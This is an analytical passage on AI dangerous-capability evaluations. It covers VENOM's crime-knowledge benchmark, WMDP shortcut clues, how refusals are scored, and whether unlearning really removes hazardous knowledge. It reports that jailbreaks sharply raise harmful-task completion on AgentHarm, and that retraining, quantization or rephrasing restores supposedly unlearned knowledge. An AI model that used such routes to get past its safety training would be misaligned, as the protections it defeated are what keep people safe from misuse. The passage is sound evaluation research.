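Another test, World-Class Biology, has models write their own answers to 96 research questions instead of choosing from options. Three judge models compare each answer with a reference explanation and an expert's marking guide. Kimi K3 got 47.9% right, while the biologists with doctorates who took the test averaged less than 14%. The judge models could be wrong about some answers, but the result suggests that strong scores in biology don't depend entirely on multiple-choice options.

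SecureBio researchers Mueller and Donoughe (2026) say in *2025 in Review* that a central aim of their recent work was to go beyond asking whether a model knows biology and find out whether it meaningfully expands harmful capabilities.

### Turning underground manuals into questions

Yan and colleagues built VENOM to test knowledge of three areas of crime: drugs, explosives and firearms, and financial fraud. These are more common than crimes that require knowledge of virology. They collected manuals and handbooks that circulate in criminal communities, along with material from underground forums and darknet sites.

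They first converted the documents to text, kept the headings, and divided the text into short passages. Language models then sorted the passages by topic and wrote questions about them. Each question had to be clear, concern a fact rather than an opinion, and have an answer that the passage fully supported. The wrong options had to be plausible.

Two language models, Qwen3-32B and GLM-4-32B, helped write the questions and then scored them so that the researchers could discard poor ones. People also reviewed the questions for vague wording, missing context and unreliable facts. The researchers say they used Wikipedia to verify technical accuracy and GPT-4o with web search to help settle doubtful cases.

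About a third of the questions survived. The table shows how many there were before and after filtering and review.

| Format | Drugs | Explosives and firearms | Fraud | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, before | 4,936 | 4,877 | 13,180 | 22,993 |
| Open-ended, after | 546 | 2,737 | 2,538 | 5,821 |
| Multiple choice, before | 1,372 | 4,623 | 11,989 | 17,984 |
| Multiple choice, after | 153 | 1,369 | 2,039 | 3,561 |
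| True or false, before | 4,932 | 4,635 | 12,859 | 22,426 |
| True or false, after | 992 | 4,489 | 5,808 | 11,289 |

Only 20% of the true-or-false questions about drugs passed the checks, compared with 97% of those about explosives and firearms. Yan and colleagues don't explain the difference. The drug questions may have been worse to begin with, or the checks may have been stricter for some subjects than for others.

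This process is cheaper than paying experts to write questions, but it gives less assurance that the answers are right. WMDP had at least two experts check every question. VENOM's answer key starts from underground manuals, which can be wrong. Checking against Wikipedia should catch some errors, but it works best for well-known facts and may favour them over the obscure ones that a professional criminal would need.

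GPT-4o helped check facts for the test and then took it, although Yan and colleagues say they kept the models used to build the test separate from those they tested. GLM-4-32B, which was also used to build the test, appears in their larger comparison of models. This overlap probably gave the two models little advantage, since neither scored highest on the multiple-choice tests, but it would have been easy to avoid.

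### Three ways to ask about a trick

VENOM asks about each field in three formats. In a hypothetical example of how they differ, the source is a conjuring manual and the subject is the vanishing coin.

An open-ended question might ask which movements the trick requires. The score is the share of expected keywords that appear in the reply:

keyword recall = expected keywords in the reply ÷ all expected keywords.

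If the key lists "palm", "left hand", "wave" and "misdirection", a reply containing only the first two scores 50%. This tests free recall, but not very precisely, because a correct explanation in other words may lose marks and a false one may gain some by using the right vocabulary.

A multiple-choice question gives one correct account of the trick and three false ones. The researchers ask it three times with the options in different orders, and the model gets credit only if it chooses the correct account all three times. This rule is stricter than WMDP's.

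In a true-or-false question, the model has to say whether a single claim is correct, such as "the coin ends up in the performer's sleeve." Random guessing would give the right answer half the time.

### What the models knew

Yan and colleagues gave these questions to GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and two versions of Qwen2.5, with 32 billion and 7 billion weights. They tested each model with and without a request to explain its reasoning, and at two settings of temperature, which controls how varied its replies are. The ranges below cover all four combinations, with the three fields counting equally.

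| Model | Keyword recall | Multiple choice, right in all three orders | True or false |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23–27% | 50–55% | 64–67% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17–28% | 56–62% | 62–65% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 22–25% | 52–58% | 62–65% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24–26% | 41–46% | 64–65% |

The paper's text gives a range of 23–29% for keyword recall, but its table of averages runs from about 17% to 28%. The lowest average comes from DeepSeek-V3 when it answered without explaining its reasoning.

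All four models were much better at choosing the right answer than at supplying the details themselves. Calderon and colleagues found a similar difference between recognition and free recall with Wikipedia facts. However, one score counts keywords and the other counts whole questions, so the gap between them doesn't measure how many facts the models recognised but couldn't recall.

Refusals may also have lowered keyword recall. Yan and colleagues asked these questions without a jailbreak and don't report how often the models declined. A bare refusal would contain few or none of the expected keywords, so it would score about as low as an answer from a model that lacked the knowledge. A model has less reason to refuse a question it can answer with just a letter or the word "true", which could account for some of the gap between the formats.

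Asking DeepSeek-V3 for reasoning raised its keyword recall from about 17% to 27% at the lower temperature. On drug questions, recall rose from 18% to 39%. The model can't have learned the extra facts between the two tests, so its lower score underestimated what it knew. Part of the gain could come from longer replies, which have more chances to include a keyword.

Reasoning had the opposite effect on multiple-choice questions, lowering every model's average score. Yan and colleagues attribute this to overconfident errors. Working through the question afresh each time may also make it harder for a model to give the same answer three times.

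The results for each field vary more than the averages suggest. The next table gives the lowest and highest scores among the four models, again across all settings.

| Field | Keyword recall | Multiple choice, right in all three orders | True or false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 18–40% | 42–62% | 60–67% |
| Explosives and firearms | 20–32% | 31–61% | 56–72% |
| Fraud | 11–15% | 49–64% | 61–69% |

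Yan and colleagues say that models scored consistently lower on explosives and firearms, and that they did better on fraud because ordinary training text covers it more. Their table contradicts this for free recall, where fraud has by far the lowest scores. This may be due to how they count keywords. There are more ways to describe a confidence trick than to name a chemical, so a good answer about fraud is more likely to miss the expected words.

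### Larger and newer models

Yan and colleagues also gave multiple-choice questions to 14 other models. They used 200 questions from each field except drugs, where they used all 153. The table shows the average over the three fields for seven of these models. The last column gives the share of questions that a model got right in at least one of the three orders.

| Model | Right in all three orders | Right at least once |
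|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 28.7% | 71.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.4% | 90.0% |
| Qwen2 7B | 46.6% | 77.9% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 47.4% | 77.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 56.0% | 86.6% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 57.3% | 83.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash preview | 68.6% | 89.1% |

The larger Qwen models generally did better when they had to be right every time, but the trend is weaker than Yan and colleagues suggest when they conclude that size helps a model retain this kind of knowledge. The 14-billion-weight model barely beat the 7-billion-weight one, which belongs to an earlier generation. In the main test, size made a clear difference only in multiple choice. Qwen2.5-7B did slightly better than Qwen2.5-32B at free recall. It also did better on true-or-false questions when the models answered without explaining their reasoning, and only slightly worse when they explained it.

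Llama 4 Maverick scored 56.0% on VENOM and 86.4% on WMDP biology, but the scores aren't directly comparable because VENOM counts a question as correct only if the model answers it correctly in all three orders. The table shows that the model answered another 30.6% of VENOM's questions correctly in only one or two orders. Scoring each order separately would add between a third and two thirds of those 30.6 percentage points, raising its VENOM score to roughly 66–76%. That is below its WMDP biology score but close to its 76.5% on WMDP chemistry, so much of the apparent gap between the two benchmarks comes from the scoring rule.

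All the tested models date from 2025 or earlier. The GPT-4o version is from August 2024 and the DeepSeek-V3 version is from March 2025. Since then, leading scores have risen only a little on WMDP biology but considerably on the virology test. Current models would probably do better on VENOM too, but these trends don't show by how much.

Tseng and colleagues' newer LJ-Bench covers many more types of crime than VENOM, but it tests compliance, so it doesn't update VENOM's knowledge scores.

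### Limited knowledge or strong potential?

Yan and colleagues draw two conclusions that are hard to reconcile. They first say that models show "limited and inconsistent" knowledge of real crime, often missing key details or failing to tell fact from invention. Later, they say that models have "strong potential" in criminal knowledge and planning, and warn that criminals could retrain open models to use that potential.

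The first conclusion rests on the stricter measures: keyword recall, true-or-false accuracy, and the share of multiple-choice questions that models answered correctly in all three orders. The second rests partly on planning tasks and partly on the share they answered correctly in at least one of the three orders. The four main models got 82–84% of the questions right in at least one order and 48–58% right in all three. Yan and colleagues take the difference as a sign that the models hold a lot of criminal knowledge they can't use reliably.

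Getting a question right at least once in three tries is weak evidence that a model knows the answer, since picking an option at random each time would achieve this 58% of the time. Counting one correct answer is reasonable because models can hold facts that they fail to recall, but it also favors models that change their answers between tries. Llama 3.1 8B got more questions right at least once than Gemini did, although it was right in every order only about half as often.

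The paper also gives no human scores for comparison, so it is hard to say what would count as limited knowledge. Experts' 22.1% on the virology test would look like poor knowledge to a reader who didn't know that experts had taken it. A score of 55% on VENOM's multiple-choice questions would be impressive if fraud investigators or forensic chemists scored 30% under the same rule, but not if they scored 95%.

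In 2024 and early 2025, ordinary models could recognise a fair amount of what criminal manuals contain. They supplied far fewer of the expected details when they had to write an answer, perhaps partly because of refusals and the way the test counts keywords. The scores don't establish whether the models could make a criminal more capable.

### The missing comparison with jailbreaks

Yan and colleagues' main claim is that jailbreak success doesn't match criminal knowledge. They contrast the modest knowledge scores with a chart showing that jailbreaks got models to respond to nearly all of AdvBench's harmful requests. The two sets of results come from different models and questions.

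| | Jailbreak results | Main knowledge results |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3 8B | GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen2.5-7B |
| Questions | AdvBench's harmful requests | VENOM's questions on three fields |
| Scoring | GPT-4 as judge | Answer key |

GPT-4o might be harder to jailbreak than GPT-3.5 or know more, and either difference could change the size of the gap. Many of AdvBench's requests also ask for procedures or pieces of writing rather than facts, so a model's success on them is weak evidence of how it would do on VENOM. The comparison doesn't measure a mismatch but makes one plausible, especially since the paper's other tests show that judge models often accept false answers.

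For a proper comparison, a tester would ask the same model the same questions under a jailbreak, and record both the judge's verdict on each reply and its score against the answer key. The tester would also need the model's score without a jailbreak, to tell whether wrong answers came from ignorance or from the jailbreak impairing the model.

The Beam report comes closer to such a comparison for biology, because all 13 models took both refusal and knowledge tests. The refusal test consisted of 398 high-risk requests that the models should have declined. Muse Glimmer refused 77.1% of them, Beam 64.6% and gpt-oss-120b 61.3%, while none of the other ten refused more than 35.9%.

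Two models with very different refusal rates can score almost the same on a test of dangerous biology. On the questions about human pathogens, Beam came first with 61%, just ahead of GLM-5.2 with 60.7%, yet Beam refused 64.6% of the high-risk requests and GLM-5.2 at most 35.9%. The requests differed from the knowledge questions, so the results don't show which withheld answers Beam knew.

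## What a score on a knowledge test proves

Beam's 61% on the pathogen questions may overstate its knowledge, because some of its right answers may have been guesses and others may have come from clues in the options. Scores can also be too low because of refusals, mistakes in the answer key, or facts that the model has stored but doesn't produce until someone trains it further.

### Guessing three times

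On VENOM's multiple-choice questions, Yan and colleagues' main models got 48–58% right in all three orders and 82–84% right at least once. The researchers took this gap as a sign of latent knowledge. They did not correct for guessing, but their published scores are enough to calculate a correction.

Suppose a model knows a share k of the answers and always gets those right. On every other question it picks one of the four options at random, and each pick is independent of the last. The chance of three right guesses in a row is (1/4)³, or 1/64. The chance of three wrong ones is (3/4)³, or 27/64, which leaves 37/64 for at least one right guess. The expected scores are

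right in all three orders = k + (1 − k) × 1/64

right at least once = k + (1 − k) × 37/64.

If k is 55%, the model should get about 56% of the questions right every time and 81% right at least once. The four models scored close to this, so guessing can explain most of the supposed latent knowledge. The share of questions a model gets right every time is a much better estimate of k, because random guessing adds at most 1.6 percentage points to it.

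Combining the two formulas removes k and predicts one score from the other:

right at least once = 1 − 3/7 × (1 − right in all three orders).

The table applies this to seven of the other models that took the test. The predictions are calculated from Yan and colleagues' scores and are not results from their paper.

| Model | Right at least once, reported | Right at least once, predicted from guessing |
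|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71.4% | 69.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90.0% | 72.3% |
| Qwen2 7B | 77.9% | 77.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 77.2% | 77.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.6% | 81.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 83.6% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash preview | 89.1% | 86.5% |

Llama 3.1 8B is the clear exception. On explosives and firearms, it got 25.5% of the questions right every time and 86.0% right at least once, compared with the 68% the formula predicts. Sampling error on 200 questions is only about five points either way, and the model exceeded the prediction by a similar margin on drugs and fraud.

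Partial knowledge could explain this. A model that can rule out two of the four options and guesses between the other two has a 1/8 chance of being right on all three tries and a 7/8 chance of being right at least once. If Llama knew 15% of the answers and could narrow the rest to two options, it would be right all three times on about 26% of the questions and at least once on about 89%, which is near its actual results. It would then know more about explosives than its stricter score reflects, though not enough to answer reliably.

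A model that tends to pick the same position could produce a similar pattern without any knowledge. If the right answer appeared in a different position each time, a model that always chose the first option would never be right in all three orders, but it would be right in one of them on three quarters of the questions. Yan and colleagues say the orders were random, which makes this explanation less likely. They don't report how often each model chose each position, though those figures would help settle the question.

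Guessing raises scores even more on true-or-false questions. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, its expected score is k + (1 − k)/2, so k is twice the score minus 1. The main models' scores of 62–67% correspond to knowing about 23–34% of the answers, compared with 40–62% for multiple choice after the same kind of correction. False beliefs may explain some of the difference, because a model that is confidently wrong scores lower than one that guesses. The multiple-choice questions may also have been easier to answer without the relevant knowledge.

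### Answers that show in the options

Suppose a question asks how a coin vanishes, and the options are "It melts", "It turns invisible", "A magnet lifts it" and "The performer pretends to pass it to the other hand but keeps it hidden in the first". Someone who knew nothing about magic tricks might choose the last option because it is the longest and most carefully worded. It is still the longest when the options are reshuffled, so asking the question three times in different orders doesn't protect against this kind of guess.

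A model can score above chance on WMDP's biology questions without knowing the biology. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that always choosing the longest option gets 46% of them right, against 25% for random guessing. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports 42% for the same method, and adds that options such as "All of the above" are usually correct when they appear.

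O'Brien and colleagues also gave three models the options without the questions. Llama 3.3 70B chose the correct answer 54.7% of the time, Llama 4 Scout 51.4% and OLMo 2 32B 50.1%. Llama 3.3's training data reportedly ends before WMDP's release, so that model probably hadn't memorised the test.

All three models got the same 405 questions right, or 31.8% of the 1,273. If their successes had been unrelated, all three would have been right on only about 14%. The clues therefore seem to lie in particular questions, so dropping those questions can remove many of the clues. O'Brien and colleagues set the 405 questions aside and kept the other 868 as a more robust test.

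They also tested the model without showing it the options. They separately calculated the probability the model gave each option as an answer to the question, adjusted for length, and counted the most probable option as the model's choice. They used 1,076 questions that still made sense in this format. Random guessing would score 25% in every column of the table.

| Model | All questions | The 405 shortcut questions | The other 868 | Options hidden |
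|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.4% | 89.1% | 64.6% | 46.3% |
| Tulu-3 8B | 69.6% | 87.2% | 61.4% | 49.8% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 67.3% | 86.7% | 58.3% | 42.9% |
| Gemma-3 4B Instruct | 63.9% | 85.7% | 53.7% | 38.1% |

After a correction for guessing, the estimated share of answers that Llama 3.1 knows is 63% based on the first column, 53% based on the third and 28% based on the last. Part of the drop probably comes from the formats themselves. A model may know a fact but assign a low probability to the test's wording of it, which would lower its score when the options are hidden.

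Models that knew the subject may also have found some of the 405 questions easy. If only one of four statements about a virus is true, a model that knows this can choose it without seeing the question. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, gives a harmless example with the options Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might choose the can because it is the only drink, or because it works out that the question is probably about recycling, which requires some knowledge of what can be recycled.

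A model that can exploit clues in the answer choices does not necessarily rely on them when it can read the question. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, tested 12 models on 820 commonsense questions chosen to expose such reliance and found no sign of it. This is good evidence against dismissing multiple-choice scores altogether. But models usually know the answers to commonsense questions, and clues may matter more when the subject is obscure.

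In the sparse-autoencoder study, a small model, Gemma 2B, got 172 WMDP biology questions right in all 24 possible orders of the options. It also got 39 of those right in all 24 orders when given only the options, so it didn't need the question for nearly a quarter of its most consistent answers.

VENOM may have similar problems. Language models wrote its questions and options, and *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that model-written options seem to make such clues more common. Yan and colleagues don't report testing any model on the options alone. In the only multiple-choice example their paper prints, the right answer is the longest option. One example proves little, but the check would be easy to run on all 3,561 questions.

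Removing the clues completely is harder. *Answer Matching* trained models to answer from the options alone, and they reached 87% on HellaSwag, a commonsense test. They reached 93% on GoldenSwag, even though models prompted with only the options do worse there than on HellaSwag. O'Brien and colleagues' 868 remaining questions may therefore still contain clues that their three models missed.

### Refusals marked as mistakes

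Yan and colleagues report no refusal rates for VENOM, which makes some low scores hard to interpret. Claude 3 Haiku got 20.5% of the explosives and firearms questions right in all three orders, the lowest score of any model in any field. It may have lacked the knowledge or declined to answer.

Its other score limits the second explanation. The model got 62.5% of the questions right at least once, so it can't have declined more than 37.5% of them all three times. If it guessed at random among four options whenever it neither knew the answer nor declined, the two scores imply that it declined about 6% of the questions all three times. If it could narrow the options to two, as Llama 3.1 may have done, they imply about 30%. These estimates are rough because they ignore questions that it declined only once or twice, but they show how much the interpretation depends on an unreported refusal rate.

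*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) suggests that refusals are less of a problem when a model only has to pick a letter. The researchers removed the options from WMDP questions and put each question to Llama 3.1 8B ten times and to Qwen3-8B eight times. They then gave the models the original multiple-choice versions and took the most probable next word or symbol as the answer, counting anything other than A, B, C or D as a refusal. The models almost never refused the multiple-choice versions, even for questions they had mostly refused without the options.

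The two models' multiple-choice accuracy was also about the same whether they had never, sometimes or usually refused the open version, so a refusal was almost no evidence of whether they could recognise the right answer. This may not hold for Claude 3 Haiku, or when VENOM's questions ask for reasoning before the answer letter. But it suggests that refusals could have lowered VENOM's open-ended scores much more than its multiple-choice ones.

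Testers disagree about how to score a refusal. *JMed48k* (2026), a test based on Japanese medical licensing exams, marks refusals as wrong, on the grounds that an exam measures correct answers. It also includes a separate check that forces the model to guess, but this doesn't change the main score. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), which tests how models handle biosecurity tasks, leaves refused attempts out of the pass rate and reports refusals separately. OpenAI sometimes calculates a second score that counts refusals as correct, as it did in its tests of GPT-6 Astra.

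*Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) uses a more informative method. It records each response as correct, incorrect or refused, then repeats the refused questions and instructs the model to answer. A second refusal counts as wrong.

Suppose the magician's model answers 100 questions about tricks, getting 50 right and 20 wrong, and refuses the other 30. When the tester asks those 30 again, the model gets 12 right.

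| Treatment of refusals | Score |
|---|---|
| Marked wrong | 50% |
| Left out | 71% |
| Asked again | 62% |
| Marked correct | 80% |

The first and last rows show the lowest and highest scores the model could have reached by answering everything. Leaving refusals out gives 50 ÷ 70, or 71%, and assumes the model would have done equally well on the questions it refused. Asking again tests that assumption, but only if the instruction gets the model to try.

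Marking refusals wrong instead of leaving them out can reverse a ranking of models. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) compared Fable 5, an Anthropic model that often refused biomedical questions, with three models that rarely did. On every test where Fable 5 refused a substantial share of the questions, it came last when refusals were marked wrong and first when they were left out. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, it correctly answered 96.6% of the questions it didn't refuse, while the other models scored 94.3–96.0% overall.

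Leaving out refusals would inflate Fable 5's score if it had refused mainly the hard questions. That seems unlikely on MedQA. All three other models correctly answered 215 of the 258 questions on which Fable 5 lost marks, so most of those questions were probably not very difficult.

### Mistakes in the answer key

A model can also lose marks for a correct answer. Basing VENOM's answer key on passages from underground manuals keeps it faithful to them, but the manuals may be wrong. If an old conjuring manual wrongly claimed that the coin goes up the performer's sleeve, a model that gave the real method would lose a mark, and one that repeated the manual's mistake would gain one.

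If 10% of the answers in a test's key were wrong, an expert who knew every fact would score at most 90% on questions with a single accepted answer. A model that had learned the same mistakes from the manuals behind the key could score 100%. The test would then rank the model above the expert, even though anyone who followed the model's advice would fail one time in ten.

The checks against Wikipedia and the web should have caught some of these mistakes, and reviewers corrected, expanded or removed questions whose facts they couldn't verify. But the paper doesn't give an error rate for the questions that survived, so it is hard to judge how well the checks worked. It also describes the human review in two ways, once as covering every question and once as covering only those the two filtering models left uncertain. If the second description is right, reviewers may not have seen mistakes that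 both models accepted with confidence.

The filtering may also have affected which facts were tested. The two models rated each question for uncertainty, harmfulness and social impact, and the researchers kept only questions with high confidence and high value. If language models tend to be more confident about facts that appear often in their training data, the filter would have removed a larger share of the obscure questions. A high score on the rest would overstate how much of the original manuals a model has learned.

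Keyword scoring adds another source of error to the open-ended questions. The key for the vanishing coin might list "palm", "left hand", "wave" and "misdirection". A reply that the coin stays in the hand it started in while the audience looks at the other one would then score zero, even though it is correct. The keyword recall scores of 17–28% are therefore weak evidence that models couldn't supply the facts, and a reader can't correct the scores without seeing the replies.

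SecureBio's World-Class Biology test compares the meaning of a reply with a reference answer, so it doesn't penalise a correct paraphrase. The score can still be wrong if the reference answer is wrong or the judge model makes a mistake in the comparison.

### Knowledge that comes back

A model that holds the facts can still score low on a sound test, even if it refuses no questions. Researchers can check this with unlearned models, because they know what those models could answer before the unlearning. Li and colleagues' unlearning method lowered WMDP scores in two subjects almost to the level of guessing, but it may only have made the facts harder to retrieve.

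Deeb and Roger (2024) define removal strictly in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* For example, if a method has removed the answer to whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949, the model's weights should be the same, apart from chance variation, as they would be if the true answer had been the other year.

Nobody can test directly whether a model still holds facts after unlearning, so researchers look for signs that it does. Deeb and Roger divide the unlearned facts into five groups that have little to do with each other, retrain the model on four, and test it on the fifth. They leave the fifth group out of the retraining because the model could simply relearn any facts it was shown. Learning the years of some events shouldn't reveal the years of others, so if accuracy on the fifth group rises, the retraining has probably uncovered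 facts that the model already held.

They did this with Llama 3 8B and several sets of questions, including the years of twentieth-century events and a version of WMDP from which they had removed overlapping questions. Each group had 157 questions, so the model retrained on 628 and took a test on the remaining 157. They calculated

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same retraining.

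For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every unlearning method tested that left the model's other abilities largely intact. These methods had left most of the information in the weights.

The recovery rate slightly overstates how much the retraining restored, because it includes lucky guesses. If the original model scored 60% on four-option questions, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 52.8%. A model that knew nothing would score 25% by guessing, for a recovery rate of 42%. Above that 25%, the retraining would still have restored 27.8 of a possible 35 percentage points, or 79%.

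One of the methods Deeb and Roger tested was RMU, which Li and colleagues introduced along with WMDP. Deeb and Roger point out that classifiers trained on the hidden states of RMU models do poorly at finding the right answers, yet jailbreaks can still extract them. This makes Li and colleagues' own check with such classifiers less reassuring, because a fact can be in the weights without showing up in the hidden states that a classifier examines.

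Other studies restore knowledge without teaching any of the missing subject. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, found that training on unrelated data could almost completely restore performance after RMU and another method. Rephrasing the questions, or putting five examples in the prompt, sometimes raised accuracy more than tenfold. Accuracy can only rise that much if it starts below 10%, and random guessing on a four-option test would score about 25%. A score so far below chance suggests that something other than ignorance is affecting the answers.

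*Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) reports that existing unlearning methods also fail when someone compresses a model to four bits per weight by rounding each weight to one of 16 values. Rounding can't add facts about biology, so any that reappear must still have been in the model after unlearning.

Some methods presented as unlearning hardly affect recognition. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) describes one that cut the attack success rate on hazardous requests by 91.4% for the small model Qwen3.5-4B. The model's accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions fell only from 49.3% to 48.0%. The researchers conclude that their method mainly steers the model towards refusing and doesn't erase the facts. A tester who looked only at the attack success rate would have thought the model had lost most of its dangerous knowledge.

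### Knowledge that was never there

The best comparison for an unlearned model is one that never learned the subject. O'Brien and colleagues built such models by filtering the training text. They listed 6,178 terms common in papers related to biological threats. Their strong filter removed every document containing two or more of these terms, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. A weaker version used a classifier to restore some of the harmless documents in the final stage.

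They then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on the filtered and unfiltered text. Filtering barely changed general knowledge. The filtered models scored 43.2% and 44.8% on MMLU, and the unfiltered one scored 44.9%. The table shows the models' scores on WMDP's biology questions.

| Training text | All questions | The 405 shortcut questions | The other 868 | Options hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
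| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% | 36.3% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% | 24.4% |
| Weaker filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% | 26.8% |

The filtered models did no better than guessing when the options were hidden, but they still scored about 40% on the ordinary test. A model with almost none of the knowledge that WMDP biology is supposed to measure can therefore score 40% on it. More capable models may score even higher without that knowledge, since Llama 3.3 70B reached 54.7% from the options alone.

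Some of the filtered models' 40% could reflect real knowledge. The models were still trained on a good deal of general biology, and the filter was imperfect. In a check on labelled documents, the list of terms caught 98% of the relevant ones, though more than half of what it flagged was irrelevant. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) also notes that early language models sometimes picked up knowledge that seemed to be missing from their training text.

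Unfamiliarity with multiple-choice tests doesn't explain the filtered models' lower scores. O'Brien and colleagues gave a filtered and an unfiltered model almost 99,000 multiple-choice practice documents, and each improved by only about two percentage points on the 868 questions.

O'Brien and colleagues also compared the filtered models with unfiltered models that had gone through circuit breaking, a kind of training that scrambles a model's hidden states when it processes hazardous text. The circuit-broken models scored lower than the filtered ones on the 868 multiple-choice questions. But when the researchers trained both kinds on ordinary Wikipedia text, the circuit-broken models quickly regained their knowledge and the filtered ones gained none, so the circuit-broken models had retained more of the facts despite their lower scores.

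Training on about 300 million words and word fragments of threat-related biology text raised the filtered models' scores, but they resisted relearning for far longer than models protected only by later training. O'Brien and colleagues take this as a sign that the knowledge was missing. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) disputes that reading. It reports that adjusting some of the unfiltered model's weights left its answers unchanged but made it relearn the subject more slowly than the filtered model. Slow relearning therefore doesn't prove by itself that a model lacks the knowledge. It is better evidence that training on harmless text restored none of the knowledge, especially alongside the chance-level scores when the answer options were hidden.

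A model that lacks facts can still use them if they are in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology abstracts and found that the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. A low score on a knowledge test therefore doesn't show how the model would perform with a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues add that the model may add little in such cases, since a person could use the same search tool without it.

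## From criminal knowledge to criminal potential

A model's criminal potential is how much it could contribute to a real crime. This depends partly on what the model offers beyond an ordinary web search, so even a perfect score on a recall benchmark matters little if a search turns up the same answers. It also depends on planning, hands-on skill and the ability to adapt, which recall benchmarks don't test.

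Suppose a beginner wants to perform the vanishing coin at a birthday party and gets help from a model that can reproduce a whole conjuring manual. Planning means choosing the steps and ordering them so that the coin is in the right hand before anyone looks. Hands-on skill means being able to carry out the steps, which takes practice that no written explanation can replace. Adapting means changing the plan when something goes wrong, such as a child demanding to see the other hand. The model's advantage over a web search is how much better the show goes with the model's help than with the internet alone.

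Even perfect knowledge makes little difference if the other parts are weak. Suppose the show works only if the beginner knows the method (a 50% chance), has a workable plan (80%), performs the moves properly (20%) and recovers from any interruption (50%), and that these chances are independent. The chance of success is then 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 4%. A model that raises the first chance to 100% doubles this to 8%. But if a web search would have raised the first chance to 90%, the show would have succeeded 7.2% of the time without the model, so the model adds less than one percentage point.

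### Planning the harmless version

Yan and colleagues tested planning without asking for any harmful plans. They took 50 harmful requests from AdvBench and used language models to turn each into three harmless tasks with a similar structure. For example, a request for a program that sends malicious messages became a request for one that sends anonymous supportive messages. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then rated the plans from 0 to 1 for completion (resources, timing and likely problems) and coherence (how well the steps fit together).

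| Model | Completion | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.861 | 0.722 |
| GPT-4o | 0.848 | 0.708 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.845 | 0.711 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.842 | 0.700 |

Yan and colleagues conclude that the models are strong planners. But the best and worst models are only about two points apart on each measure, even though Qwen2.5-7B is by far the smallest and did much worse than DeepSeek-V3 on VENOM's multiple-choice questions. Even small models may plan well, or the judge may give about 0.85 to any fluent, tidy list of steps. Scores for deliberately bad plans, such as good ones with the steps shuffled, would help settle this, but the paper has none. The judge also rated how well each plan allowed for setbacks, partly to stop general fluency from inflating the scores, but those ratings don't appear in the results.

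The test also assumes that a model able to plan the harmless task could plan the harmful one. This is plausible for the messaging program, since the code would be almost the same. It is much less plausible for another of Yan and colleagues' examples, which pairs destroying humanity with getting rid of pests. A model that can plan pest control could probably outline a plan for destroying humanity, but that doesn't mean the plan would work.

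A direct check would be to give a helpful-only model both versions of each task and compare the plans. Yan and colleagues didn't do this, but an earlier benchmark comes close.

### Harmful tasks and their harmless twins

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) tests models as agents, which use tools such as web search and email to complete tasks. It contains 110 harmful tasks in 11 categories, including fraud and cybercrime, and a harmless counterpart for each. For example, one harmful task involves ordering a fake passport, and its counterpart involves reporting a lost passport to a consulate.

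Each task requires two to eight tools. The score depends mostly on fixed checks, such as whether the model used the tools in the right order and emailed the right address. A model can earn partial credit. A judge model assesses only narrow points, such as whether an email is on topic. The benchmark counts refusals separately. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026), which uses the same benchmark, explains that the refusal check covers every message in a run because a model may refuse after using some tools.

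The table shows the results for two of the 15 models.

| | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals without a jailbreak | 48.9% | 85.2% |
| Score without a jailbreak | 48.4% | 13.5% |
| Refusals with a jailbreak | 13.6% | 16.7% |
| Score with a jailbreak | 72.7% | 68.7% |
| Score with a jailbreak, refused tasks left out | 84.2% | 81.9% |
| Score on harmless twins, refused tasks left out | 89.9% | 82.0% |

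If refused tasks scored zero, the overall score would be

score = (1 − refusal rate) × score on tasks not refused.

For the jailbroken GPT-4o, this gives 0.864 × 84.2%, or 72.7%, which matches its actual score. For Claude it gives 68.2%, slightly below the actual 68.7%, probably because some runs earned partial credit before Claude refused. Claude could therefore do the tasks about as well as GPT-4o, and its 13.5% without a jailbreak mostly reflected its refusals.

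The last two rows support the idea that skill carries over from harmless tasks to harmful ones. Claude did equally well on both, and GPT-4o lost less than six points. However, the tasks mainly test whether a model can use tools in a sensible order. The tools are simulated and supply most of the information the model needs, so it can order the fake passport without knowing anything about forgery. Andriushchenko and colleagues describe the tasks as relatively easy and say that completing them doesn't in itself amount to a dangerous ability. Jailbreaks may also reduce performance more on harder tasks, as they did on Zhu and colleagues' longer biology tasks.

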